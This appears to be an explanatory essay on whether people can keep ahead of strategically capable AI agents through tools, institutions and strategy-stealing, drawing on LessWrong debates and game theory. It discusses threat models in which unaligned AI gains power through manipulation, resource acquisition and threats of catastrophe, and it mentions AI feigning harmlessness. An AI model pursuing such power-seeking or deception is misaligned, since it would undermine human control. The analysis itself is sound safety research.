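# Can advanced AI use human tools and institutions to match human strategic capacity?

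## What the question is and where it comes from

Strategic capacity is the ability of a person, a group or an AI agent to get what it wants in the real world against others who also plan, given the resources it has. An AI agent here means a program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts along the way, for example by running software, sending messages or spending money. Much of human strategic capacity comes from augmentations, which are any tools, information, institutions or changes to the body that raise it. People keep accounts, gather intelligence, and found companies and armies, and they may one day enhance the brain itself. If AI agents become good strategists, people might hope to stay ahead of them by improving these augmentations. An augmentation that works only in a human brain might give people a lead, but one that AI agents can use just as easily gives people no obvious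 lead.

The question took this form in early 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, benwr (2025) proposed a threshold for dangerous AI agents, and a commenter asked whether people could keep that threshold out of reach. The post was online by 14 February 2025, when another LessWrong essay, *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, linked to it. The previous September, in *Bounty for Evidence on Some of Palisade Research's Beliefs*, benwr and Ladish (2024) had offered cash for the best evidence for and against 21 beliefs about AI held at Palisade Research. One was that a strategic AI system will try to look harmless, or friendly to human goals, whether or not it is.

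### The threshold

benwr wanted to know at what point humanity should count as having "lost the game" to AI agents. The usual milestones did not seem to help. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system as capable as a person across the board), superintelligence and the full automation of labour all leave open which capabilities would bring about a point of no return. A system might fall short of AGI on most definitions and still be dangerous. It would not matter, in benwr's example, if an AI could not physically solve a Rubik's Cube, since it could pay or persuade someone who can. Conversely, a system better than the best human in every domain would have many skills with no bearing on power, and some of those might be harder to build than the strategic ones.

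So benwr proposed to watch for strategically superhuman agents, meaning AI agents that outdo even the best groups of humans when it comes to acting strategically in the real world. Among people, the relevant skills tend to belong to world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. They do not amount to a single capability, and which of them matter depends on the circumstances. For present circumstances benwr lists at least these:

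- accurate prediction of the world in some broad domain, and especially of individual people and groups;
- social skills, including persuasion, manipulation, delegation and coalition building;
- planning and acquiring resources over years, and changing the plan smoothly as events change.

A chief executive who sets out to buy a rival firm needs every ability on the list. A good analyst could predict how the rival's board will respond, but the chief executive also has to win over lenders and shareholders, delegate much of the work to people she can trust, and keep the funding in place if a regulator delays the deal for a year.

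benwr makes two claims about the threshold. AI agents will pose existential risks (human extinction, or a permanent loss of control over the future) no sooner than they reach the human level in strategy, and the risks will probably follow soon after that. People can build such agents without losing only if the agents' goals are compatible with human interests, or if people can model the agents' capabilities and enforce limits on them. On the day someone creates an agent that meets neither condition, humanity has lost in benwr's sense, even if nobody dies that week. From then on people would be "more like pawns than players". A later commenter suggested a third condition, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence: agents that know they do not know their objective, and therefore ask permission and defer to people. This looks more like a method for meeting benwr's first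 condition than like an alternative to it.

The post contains no measurements and no test for when an agent has crossed the threshold. benwr concedes that the threshold is as vague as its competitors but defends it as closer to the heart of the problem. That defense seems fair, since a vague description of the right quantity can be more useful than a precise description of the wrong one, but two people could still disagree about whether the same agent qualifies.

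The post also distinguishes strategic skill from rapid progress in AI research. An AI system that improved itself very quickly would have to learn about humans mostly from records, without dealing with live people during training, and benwr allows that this might not be enough to produce a superhuman strategist. benwr does not find this outcome plausible, but mentions it because many people assume that self-improvement would automatically produce one.

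### Why groups, and why the situation counts

benwr does not argue at length for comparing an agent with groups instead of with the best individual, but the reason is easy to supply. An agent that sought power against human wishes would run into governments, companies and armies. Each of these contains specialists, keeps records longer than any one memory lasts, and can act in many places at once. To out-plan a brilliant general in conversation is a much smaller thing than to defeat a general staff.

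The best groups of humans use computers, archives, lawyers and allies, so a comparison with them is also a comparison with those aids. The "human bar", as used here, is the strategic capacity of the best groups of humans with all the aids they have at the time. It rises as the aids improve.

The agent's circumstances also matter. In the comments on *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a reader objected that meeting the two conditions does not mean humanity has lost. He could make a small agent on his laptop with incompatible goals and no enforced limits, but give it hardly any money. It would achieve little, and humanity would surely not have lost. benwr replied that the threshold concerns strategic action, which involves more than strategic reasoning. An AI inside a perfectly simulated world, unable to affect anything outside it, has no strategic power however well it thinks. Likewise,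 the laptop agent is strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups.

The reader was only partly satisfied. He thought the most strategically capable groups are not very powerful without resources, though he agreed that an AI system with better-than-human strategy and, say, $10 billion "could do a fair bit of damage". He also expected the first good AI strategists to have only a limited advantage, because the people opposing them would be using other AI systems.

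He made a longer case for this view in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay about AI systems for high-level analysis and judgement. He wants people to build these systems, but argues in part of the essay that they would be less powerful than many assume. The essay says that most executives spend less than 20% of their time on high-level strategy. It adds that organisations often do well because they hold a monopoly or execute a long list of details competently, so a 20% improvement in strategy might add only 0.5% to the growth of profits. And when leaders make a major decision badly, it is often because a conflict of interest or stubbornness led them to ignore someone who had already recommended the right move.

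The percentages are illustrations (the essay cites no data for them), but the observation behind them is familiar. It counts against benwr less than it first appears to, because the essay is about giving good advice, and benwr's list includes the skills that get advice acted on. An agent that could persuade the stubborn director, or assemble a coalition to outvote him, would not face the obstacle the essay describes. The essay's case is stronger on execution and market position. If success depends largely on those, an agent needs a position in the world as well as a good mind, and what it can get access to matters more.

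benwr's list of skills includes acquiring resources, which complicates the laptop case. An agent without resources is not strategically superhuman today, but if it is connected to the internet and is very good at raising money, it may not lack them for long. We can use benwr's reply to classify the agent at a given moment, but we can't assume that the classification will still hold a month later.

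### Could people keep the bar ahead?

Another commenter saw a difficulty in the comparison with human groups, asking whether the standard for "superhuman" goes up as AI systems empower people. If it does, AI might never meet the standard, even while becoming arbitrarily powerful. If the standard instead refers to people as they are now, benwr's conclusion is surprising, because one can easily imagine agents with bad goals and no enforced limits that are still no match for people with AI help.

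The commenter did not object to the standard moving, but thought the implications needed working out. New ways to coordinate do raise the standard. Crowdfunding, for example, lets a group collect money from thousands of strangers and do things it could not do before. The commenter pointed out that if human capacity can rise, the most obvious way out of the predicament is to keep it ahead of AI. benwr called this "a fine possibility in principle" but not a central hope, because strategy-stealing should make many human augmentations available to AI systems too. benwr named brain-computer interfaces and "superbabies" as exceptions.

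Strategy-stealing means gaining what a rival gains by copying the rival's strategy. In benwr's reply, the AI copies humans, whereas in the term's better-known use in the AI literature, humans do the copying. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) discusses the assumption that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one. Neither claim implies the other.

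benwr's reply is only a few lines long, and written out in full the reasoning seems to be this:

1. An augmentation raises the human bar.
2. Through strategy-stealing, AI agents can take up most augmentations too.
3. An agent that takes up an augmentation gains at least as much from it as people do.
4. Therefore, improving most augmentations will not keep people ahead.

benwr asserts the second premise and leaves the third unstated, but the conclusion needs both. To see why, pretend for a moment that strategic capacity is a single number. Let people have H and the agent A, so that the people's lead is H − A. An augmentation adds h to the people and a to the agent, and the new lead is (H − A) + (h − a). It grows if h is larger than a, even where the agent can use the augmentation, and it shrinks if the agent gets more out of the thing than its inventors do. An archive too large for any staff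 to read might be a case of the latter. Strategic capacity is not really one number, as benwr stresses, so this is only bookkeeping. Still, it separates two matters that the word "available" runs together: whether an agent can use an augmentation at all, and how much it gains by doing so. Time matters as well. An aid that agents take ten years to copy gives people a lead for ten years, which may or may not be long enough for whatever they need to do.

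AI itself is an awkward case. When a company's directors take advice from an AI system, that system is an augmentation, and it raises the level of human capacity that a hostile agent must match. But the agent might run on the same model, in which case it has the adviser's abilities from the start and doesn't need to copy them. Any human lead would then have to come from what people add to the adviser, such as their money, legal standing or numbers.

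### Four kinds of augmentation

What an agent must do to adopt an augmentation depends a lot on the kind of augmentation. A spreadsheet is a tool, and a program with access to the right machine can operate it, often more easily than a person can. A weather forecast is information, so anyone who can read it, including an AI agent, can plan around it unless its owner keeps it secret.

Strategies that rely on institutions are harder for an AI to copy than those that rely on tools, because they require other people's consent and sometimes legal permission. Crowdfunding is an institution, since it consists of rules and expectations that let strangers pool their money. An organiser needs a platform that will accept the campaign, an account that can receive the funds, and a public willing to believe the pitch. An agent could understand every detail of how crowdfunding works and still raise nothing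 if the platform turned it away.

Coffee is an everyday example of a mild, temporary change to the body. Caffeine keeps a tired negotiator alert by acting on her nervous system, which software lacks. Both of benwr's exceptions belong in this group. A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. It does nothing without a brain to connect to, though one could call it a tool. "Superbabies" are genetically enhanced children. Parents might have them through methods such as embryo selection, which means choosing among embryos from fertility treatment based on their predicted traits.

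An AI agent plausibly cannot use either of these directly. That may not be enough to keep people ahead, because an agent has two ways around the obstacle. It might have a functional equivalent, meaning a change to the AI system that gives it the benefit an augmentation gives a human. For instance, if the benefit of an implant were a faster connection between a person and a computer, a program already running on the computer would have little need for one. Or the agent might gain indirect access by hiring, persuading or working through people who have the augmentation.

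benwr's own Rubik's Cube example points to this second route. An agent that can pay someone to solve a cube can presumably also pay someone with a brain implant, or an unusually intelligent adult who was once a selected embryo. The exception that benwr makes for BCIs and superbabies therefore holds for direct use, and needs a further argument if it is to hold for hired help. Such an argument might begin from the fact that enhanced people have aims of their own. They can refuse the job, or take it and work out who is paying them and why, and an enhancement that made them better strategists would presumably make them better at that too.

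## What game theory says about copying a rival's strategy

The idea of strategy-stealing comes from the mathematics of board games. John Nash devised the best-known example in the 1940s for Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells. Each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides with a chain of stones. The stones never move, and the game cannot end in a draw. Nash proved that the first player always wins with perfect play.

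Silva (2007) proves that the first player in Hex has a winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, one of the two players must have a winning strategy. Suppose it is the second player. The first player can then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy as though she were the second player. If the strategy later requires the cell where the ignored stone lies, she already has it, so she places another stone at random and ignores that one instead. An extra stone can never hurt her in Hex, so she wins. But the two players cannot both win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy, and the first player must have one.

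The proof requires that both sides have the same moves, with the same results, and that an extra move never does harm. Modern Go usually doesn't meet the first condition, because the second player gets compensation points. In chess an extra move can do harm, because in some positions every available move leaves the player worse off than passing would, if the rules allowed it.

In this argument, the first player uses a strategy that the second player would have had, without spying on or imitating an opponent. The proof does not identify that strategy. The second player cannot use the same argument because she is a stone behind. So even in Hex, "stealing" works only for a side that is at least as well placed as its rival.

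### Majorities that copy minorities

A contest between people and AI agents could have many sides of very different sizes. Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* proves two theorems about what a coalition can count on in such a contest. In a unit-sum game, each of n players picks an action from the same list, and player i receives a share sᵢ that is never negative. The shares always add up to one (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1), so one side's gain is another's loss. They may also depend on some fact about the world that the players do not know. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' names merely swaps their shares, so no player has a built-in advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is the rule, possibly random, by which they choose.

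Taylor's result for majorities is that a coalition with at least k/(k+1) of the players, where k is a whole number, can expect at least k/(k+1) of the total. The coalition has to know its rival's policy. The proof works by copying:

1. The rival has at most 1/(k+1) of the players. The coalition splits into k groups, each as large as the rival, and any players left over do as they like.
2. Each group independently draws its actions from the rival's policy.
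3. There are now k+1 groups of the same size that behave in the same way. By symmetry, each of them expects the same share, v.
4. The shares of all players add up to one and none is negative, so (k+1)v is at most 1, and v is at most 1/(k+1).
5. The rival gets v. The coalition gets everything else, which is at least k/(k+1).

If the coalition has 99% of the players and the rival has 1%, the coalition can form 99 copies of the rival, so k is 99. Each of the 100 groups expects 1% of the total, so the coalition keeps 99%. The result is weaker for a narrow majority. If the coalition has 60% and the rival has 40%, the coalition can form only one copy, since two would take 80% of the players. So k is 1, the coalition is guaranteed half the total, and its remaining players, 20% of all players, add nothing to that guarantee.

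A better proof could not close that gap, because in some games, as a commenter pointed out under Taylor's post, a majority cannot do better than the theorem guarantees. In one such game, five players each choose red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour split the prize equally, and if everyone chooses the same colour, all five share it. Three players form a coalition against the other two, who choose one red and one blue. If the three all choose the same colour, the rival who chose the other colour wins the whole prize. If they split two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, and each gets half. The coalition has 60% of the players but can get no more than 50% of the prize.

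A minority has no comparable guarantee, as Taylor showed with a different game. Each player names a number, and those who named the most popular number split the prize equally. Suppose 100 players choose among 1,000 numbers, and 51 of them secretly agree on a number drawn at random. Each of the other 49 has one chance in 1,000 of naming it, so together they can expect less than a thousandth of the prize, and even less if the list of numbers is longer. Minorities surely do better than this in most real contests, but one such game is enough to rule out a general guarantee.

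Taylor notes a practical problem with the number game. A small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, and a spy would ruin the secret. Copying avoids this problem because each copying group needs only as much secrecy as the rival has. But the coalition must somehow learn the rival's policy, and in the real world the right action depends on each group's circumstances. A rival's plan to buy the warehouse beside its own factory is no use to 99 groups whose factories are elsewhere. They need to copy the rival's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone could work that out from another agent's policy.

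### People against unaligned AI

Copying matters in a long contest because differences in growth rates compound. The undated essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor with $100 who accidentally gives $50 to a competing firm, leaving each with $50. The firm triples its money every year, while she only doubles hers. After five years she has about 12% of the combined money, and her share keeps shrinking. If she could copy the firm's investments, her share would stay at half.

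paulfchristiano applied Taylor's theorem to a similar worry about AI. Suppose that unaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals people do not share, control 1% of the world's resources, and people control 99%. If people divide into 99 groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, they should end up with 99% of the influence over the future.

The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, people have an analogous one that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power, such as money, that the holder can decide how to use later. People need this flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run. In the simplest case, an aligned AI, which shares people's goals, follows exactly the same business plan as the unaligned AI and puts the profits in a different bank account.

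The people in this argument therefore have capable AI systems on their side. If they can build clever AI but not aligned AI, the argument fails, and paulfchristiano considers this the most important of the eleven ways he thinks the assumption could fail. Several of the others would remain even with aligned AI, because they come from ways an AI might differ from humans.

One difference is that humans are fragile. An AI that cares only about making paperclips (a stock example of an alien goal) could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. People cannot make the same threat back, because they want to stay alive and may also need to be alive to work out what they want and tell their AI systems. The asymmetry could also favor humans, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be a greater liability than a living body.

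If an aligned AI pursues whatever Paul wants, an opponent can disrupt it by changing Paul's mind instead of killing him. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few people would accept living that way. It might also be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle set of values. If so, people who hold the subtle values cannot copy a rival's campaign to promote the simple ideology.

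AI systems might coordinate more easily if their goals are easy to write down. They could agree on an explicit compromise and act together while 99 groups of humans argued over who would govern the joint venture. paulfchristiano thinks people have reasonable solutions, such as dividing the proceeds fairly, voting on how to use them, or holding a lottery for control. In the comments, Wei Dai was less sure that coordination would be easy, even in the long run.

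A reckless agent, which does not care whether the world survives, can use dangerous technologies that cautious people will not use. paulfchristiano did not expect this to matter much, because it seemed far easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. Dai replied that some people want to kill everyone and could build AI systems with that goal, and paulfchristiano agreed that they would have an advantage.

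Finally, people care about things other than influence. Suppose the AI spends its entire 1% on gaining influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99% on it and live on the rest. The contest is then 1 against 9.9, and the AI gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. This is a large gain, but the spending gap limits it, and paulfchristiano suggests that the majority might recover some of it, for instance by taxing savers. The limit on what an AI could gain by threatening a plague is less clear, because people might concede a great deal to avoid one.

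paulfchristiano concludes that the assumption is not really true but is "a good enough approximation that we can basically act as if it's true". He wants to use it as a default and then study the risk from each way it fails. He adds that in practice a large majority would not have to rely on copying, since it could stop a minority from doing something bad.

Most readers who answered a poll attached to the post doubted that conclusion. The 23 respondents gave a median probability of 28% that the approximation is good enough, and only four went above 50%. The group was small and self-selected, but its members had presumably thought about the problem. Another reader on the same forum admired the list of failures and thought it supported the opposite conclusion, that the assumption is more or less false and people should stop spending time on it.

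Dai's main objection was that people might not be able to copy a superhuman strategy while remaining in charge. If Dai plays chess against a superhuman AI, seeing that it is getting better positions does not help him get them too. He would have to hand every decision to his own chess program. paulfchristiano answered that the aligned AI would use the same procedure for finding good plans as the unaligned one, rather than watching it and imitating its moves. Similarly, the first player in Hex uses a strategy without having seen anyone play it. This answer deals with strategies too cryptic to observe, but it mostly leaves the problem of staying in charge, because people are less able to check the procedure's plans as the procedure gets better.

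### A threat the cautious side cannot copy

One of the eleven failures concerns bargaining. If 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99% cannot copy the threat because they do not want the world destroyed. paulfchristiano had no firm view on how serious this problem was. Dai later devised a small game to show that this problem can make copying fail even when both sides have identical weapons and think only about consequences.

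There are two players, A and B, and at most one of them can win.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and has a button. If A presses it, the game ends, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. A can also surrender, which makes B the winner, or pass the button to B. B then has the same three options, and pressing gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

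We can solve the game by starting with B's turn. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can foresee this. If A presses, A expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If A passes, B presses and probably wins, which is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. If A surrenders, B wins for certain, and A gets 2. So A surrenders, and B wins without either player pressing the button.

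A had the same button as B, with the same odds, and even went first. But only B was indifferent between losing to a rival and losing everything. Taylor's theorem does not apply here, because the total value depends on the outcome. It is 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose.

The result also depends on how much A minds losing to B. A surrenders only if B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A, which is 60% of the value of A's own victory. If A thought B's victory was as bad as mutual destruction, A would press. The game therefore fits a race between two companies or countries with tolerable aims better than a contest with an AI whose victory people would regard as worthless. People might still surrender to an AI, though, if they expected to live reasonably well afterwards.

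Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that once people have almost completely solved alignment, the contest is mostly unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about the long run, because such people want a share of the universe's resources, and the total is nearly fixed. He acknowledged a few exceptions, such as a physical catastrophe that destroyed the universe. He also agreed that copying can fail while alignment is unsolved, and that even afterwards people might have to defend themselves in unpleasant ways, such as by living in bunkers and limiting their exposure to outside ideas.

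Dai doubted that the total is fixed even then, since rivals might use up resources in a race to colonise space. In his example, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend part of it competing for a second. If they spend a and b, the first player ends up with (0.5 − a) + a/(a + b). When each spends 0.25, neither can gain by changing its spending alone. They split the new galaxy equally, but half of the old one is gone. Greenblatt thought the real loss would be small, because a tiny fraction of a civilisation's resources would be enough to build a huge number of probes travelling near the maximum possible speed, though he said he had not looked into this seriously.

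Dai is right that a low chance of actual waste or war does not make a contest unit-sum. In the button game, the cautious player gives up the prize even though nobody presses the button and nothing is lost. Greenblatt's reply also has limited use for benwr's question, because it assumes that alignment is solved, while benwr is worried about agents with incompatible goals.

### Can an AI minority copy humanity?

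As long as AI agents control a smaller share of resources than people do, the theorems don't support benwr's claim, in which AI agents copy people. As paulfchristiano puts it, "a majority can steal strategies from a minority, but not the other way around". His example is working with people who share one's values, which a rival can copy only if the rival's values are just as common.

Taylor's proof fails in the same way if we swap the roles, because an AI side with 1% of the players would have to form at least one group as large as its rival, which has 99%. The theorem guarantees nothing to a coalition with less than half the players, and in the number game such a coalition can end up with almost nothing. Running more copies of the AI does not obviously help, because every player in Taylor's games has equal standing. A thousand copies that share one small bank account may do the work of a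 thousand people, but their standing is closer to that of one player.

If AI agents came to hold most of the world's resources, the theorem would work in their favour. Rohin Shah, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, accepted that people would probably keep a 99% share if they had solved alignment and were not fighting among themselves. He was unsure how they would get there, because he usually worries that people will deploy AI systems without solving alignment. In that case, he would expect unaligned AIs to get most of the resources. By then it would be too late to ask whether better augmentations could keep people ahead.

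None of this shows that benwr is wrong. Taylor's theorems concern the share of a fixed total that a coalition can guarantee itself, and a minority with no guarantee may still do very well. benwr's claim requires only that an AI agent can use a particular tool, such as a spreadsheet or a fundraising method, and benefit from it.

Research on imitation in repeated games is closer to benwr's claim because it concerns a single player who watches a rival and copies what works. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) starts from an experiment in which people played a market game against various computer programs. On average, they easily beat every program except one that copied whoever had earned more in the previous round. The paper then examines how badly such an imitator could do against an opponent who never makes a mistake and always knows what the imitator will do next.

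In many two-player games, a player who copies a rival's strategy cannot fall far behind. One example is chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 points if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, she gets 1 and the other gets 4. An imitator who starts by swerving can fall 3 points behind, but only once, because from the next round he drives straight as well. If his rival keeps driving straight, he falls no further behind, but both get nothing in every round. An imitator can fall further and further behind only in games that contain a pattern like rock-paper-scissors, where every move has another that beats it. An opponent who knows that the imitator will repeat her last move can always play the move that defeats it. Military deception and bluffing are somewhat like this, and an AI agent that merely repeated what had last worked for people would be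 easy to trap.

Duersch and colleagues assume that the imitator faces the rival directly and that both have the same moves and payoffs. An AI agent might instead copy a successful human firm in a different market. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, analyses this kind of copying with an example in which Alice and Bob work for the same company. Bob sets orange juice output, and Alice sets apple juice output by copying him. Ueda proves that pure copying is guaranteed to match Bob's results only if each choice earns the same amount whatever the other players do, which is true of few markets. If Bob does well with high output because his competitor is timid, Alice may lose money every round with the same output against an aggressive one. Ueda also shows that occasional experiments with other moves can help an imitator succeed in some games where plain copying fails, so an agent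 that adapts what it copies has better prospects than one that does not.

In both kinds of study, the imitator can make any move the rival can, which is the condition most in doubt when AI agents copy people. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* names two practical limits on copying, which are that the copier must understand the rival's strategy and be able to carry it out. The essay is about people copying AI, and its example of the second limit is AlphaGo, a Go-playing program that searches through far more continuations than a person could. When AI copies people, understanding may often be the easier part, since people have written at length about how companies, campaigns and courts work. Carrying out the strategy is harder wherever it needs other people's consent, as crowdfunding does. Supporting benwr's claim would require a practical argument that AI agents can get that consent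 or do without it.

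## Whether strategic capacity lies in minds or in tools and institutions

The need for other people's consent is one reason to doubt that a clever mind is powerful by itself. Several writers go further and think humans owe their power mainly to tools, shared knowledge and organisation, so a better mind would gain less from its cleverness than one might expect. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) uses "intelligence" to mean an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" to mean a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology.

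Even if human power comes mostly from techne, that helps people against an AI agent only if the agent can't acquire the same techne or can't use it as well. Otherwise the agent could acquire most of what makes people powerful without inventing any of it.

### Minds inside a civilisation

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an "intelligence explosion" is impossible. In such an explosion, a "seed AI" slightly better than people at solving problems designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, until people are far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI", answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI.

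Chollet mainly argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. People today can do more because they have books, computers, mathematics and science. It took billions of brains and thousands of years to reach the point of building AI, so Chollet expected future AI systems to contribute to that process, as individual people do, but not to be able to run it alone.

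He also argued that if brainpower were what held us back, people with the very highest IQs would take over the world or solve problems that everyone had thought unsolvable, and in his view they don't.

Yudkowsky replied that the differences between people are too small to support this conclusion. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal, so we can learn little from his career about one that was. By the same reasoning, someone who had watched the smartest chimpanzees fail to build rockets could have concluded that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

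His reply about civilisation matters more here. "It can't eat the Internet?" he asked. An AI can read civilisation's papers and databases, and it can exchange data with its own software much faster than a person can type. People also have to teach each child from scratch, whereas they can copy an AI system along with what it has learned. This reply works even if Chollet is right about where human power comes from, because the more of that power lies in books and computers, the more an agent gains by having them.

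Chollet could answer that a mind built for one situation will not work well in another. He argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's response was that the real world contains regularities, and some methods are better than others at learning them. He used a coin of unknown bias as an example. One could always predict heads with 73% probability, which works well for one particular coin. Or one could use Laplace's rule of succession, which after M heads and N tails gives the next flip a probability of heads of

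(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. After a few hundred flips of a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, it does about as well as the fixed prediction, and it can also adapt to a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Likewise, an agent that learns well could move from one human institution to another, as an experienced manager does, though it would need some time in each.

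How much time an AI would need is a harder question. Yudkowsky's favourite example was Go. Human masters learn from older masters and a huge archive of games. AlphaGo started with that archive, but less than two years later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and taught itself to play far above the human level in three days. He saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same with scientific reasoning.

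In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason why AI may be slow to learn some skills. A game-playing program can practise against itself in simulation. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on a feedback loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but the loop took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Business and politics seem closer to driving than to Go in this respect, because a failed bid loses money and trust, and the bidder cannot start over. This is a good reason to expect slow progress on skills that an agent can learn only by dealing with live opponents, but it doesn't apply to what the agent can learn by reading.

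Yudkowsky also doubted that human groups are much stronger than their best members. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, once beat a team of thousands coordinating in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributed the team's loss to the slowness of human speech. But thousands of people who have to agree on one move at a time gain little from their numbers. A company can have its lawyers, engineers and sales staff work on different problems at once, and the human strategic capacity that AI would have to match depends on groups organised like that.

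### People who have AI too

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. They argue that people have always gained power by using tools and that AI is one more tool, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than "people acting with the help of AI".

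The commenter under *Not all capabilities will be created equal* made a similar comparison. He expected AI strategists to have only a limited advantage at first, and was "very suspicious" of the assumption that an AI with good strategy would quickly dominate all human efforts.

K. Eric Drexler developed a version of this idea in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He suggested that advanced AI might consist of many services, each doing a bounded task, instead of one agent with its own goals. People could then have very capable AI without building a strategist, and a hostile agent that appeared later would face people who already had those services. But services that people can buy may also be available to the agent, and their existence does not stop anyone from building such an agent. benwr was especially afraid of deliberate efforts to build "CEO-bots, general-bots, and president-bots".

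Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers and the other run entirely by AI. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where people can judge the product on its own merits, from long-term goals, such as setting a company's strategy for a decade, where no one can be confident of the result until it arrives. They accept for the sake of argument that AI systems with long-term goals will exist, but doubt that such a system would have much of an advantage over people who use AI with short-term goals.

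Their main argument is that looking further ahead has diminishing returns. Advanced weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast extends further, until no model does better than a simple rule of thumb. Companies and countries are also hard to predict, because many people are reacting to one another. A plan that depends on a long tree of moves and countermoves should therefore be less useful in business than in chess.

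Barak and Edelman support this with Swedish men's scores on army entrance examinations. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. The chief executives earned roughly 1.9 million kronor a year, three times the doctors' 640,000. If processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, they would expect its leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

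The scores are decent evidence that companies do not choose their leaders mainly for cognitive ability. They are weak evidence about an AI far outside the human range, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about Einstein. A top executive also has to be good at several things, and few people who are exceptional at one are exceptional at all the rest. An AI might not have the same limitation.

The argument from unpredictability also has a gap. Even if nobody can predict events five years ahead, an agent that notices a rival's mistake within the hour and changes its plan that afternoon may still do very well. benwr's list of strategic skills includes adjusting plans as events change. A long series of short-term gains can also leave a firm in a commanding position. A reader objected in a comment under the essay that an AI needs to greatly outdo people at only one kind of long-term strategy, so Barak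 and Edelman would have to rule out every kind.

Another reader questioned the distinction itself, because scientists pursue long programmes while many companies think about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and Grigori Perelman later turned the outline into a proof. If this reader is right, people who limit themselves to short-term AI may have to give up some of the most useful help.

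Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategists are hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and receives a reward for success. If every step has some chance p of leading to a dead end, the chance of getting through H steps to a useful reward is (1 − p)^H. With a 1% risk per step, a system gets through 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. When they wrote in 2022, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train language models for multi-step work, so the obstacle proved less severe than it looked. Still, nobody can test different versions of a ten-year business plan by running them thousands of times.

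Whether the human-led firm can keep up also depends on whether its chief executive can understand good advice. Barak and Edelman describe an AI adviser that explains its recommendations in terms people can check, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. They note that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took humanity thousands of years to discover. Wei Dai's chess example suggests the opposite, since he could benefit from a superhuman program only by letting it choose all his moves. The disagreement is about whether real-world strategy is more like physics, where an expert can explain a discovery, or like chess, where the only full justification for a move may be an enormous tree of variations.

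Narayanan apparently expects people to delegate a lot to AI. According to *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he described in an interview a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most or all big decisions to AI. A human-led firm would then differ from an AI-led one mainly in that someone could dismiss the AI. That power would be important if people used it, but it would not show that human judgement had kept up with AI.

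### Two predictions about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor make their view easier to test by applying it to two skills, forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They expect AI not to do much better at either than trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools.

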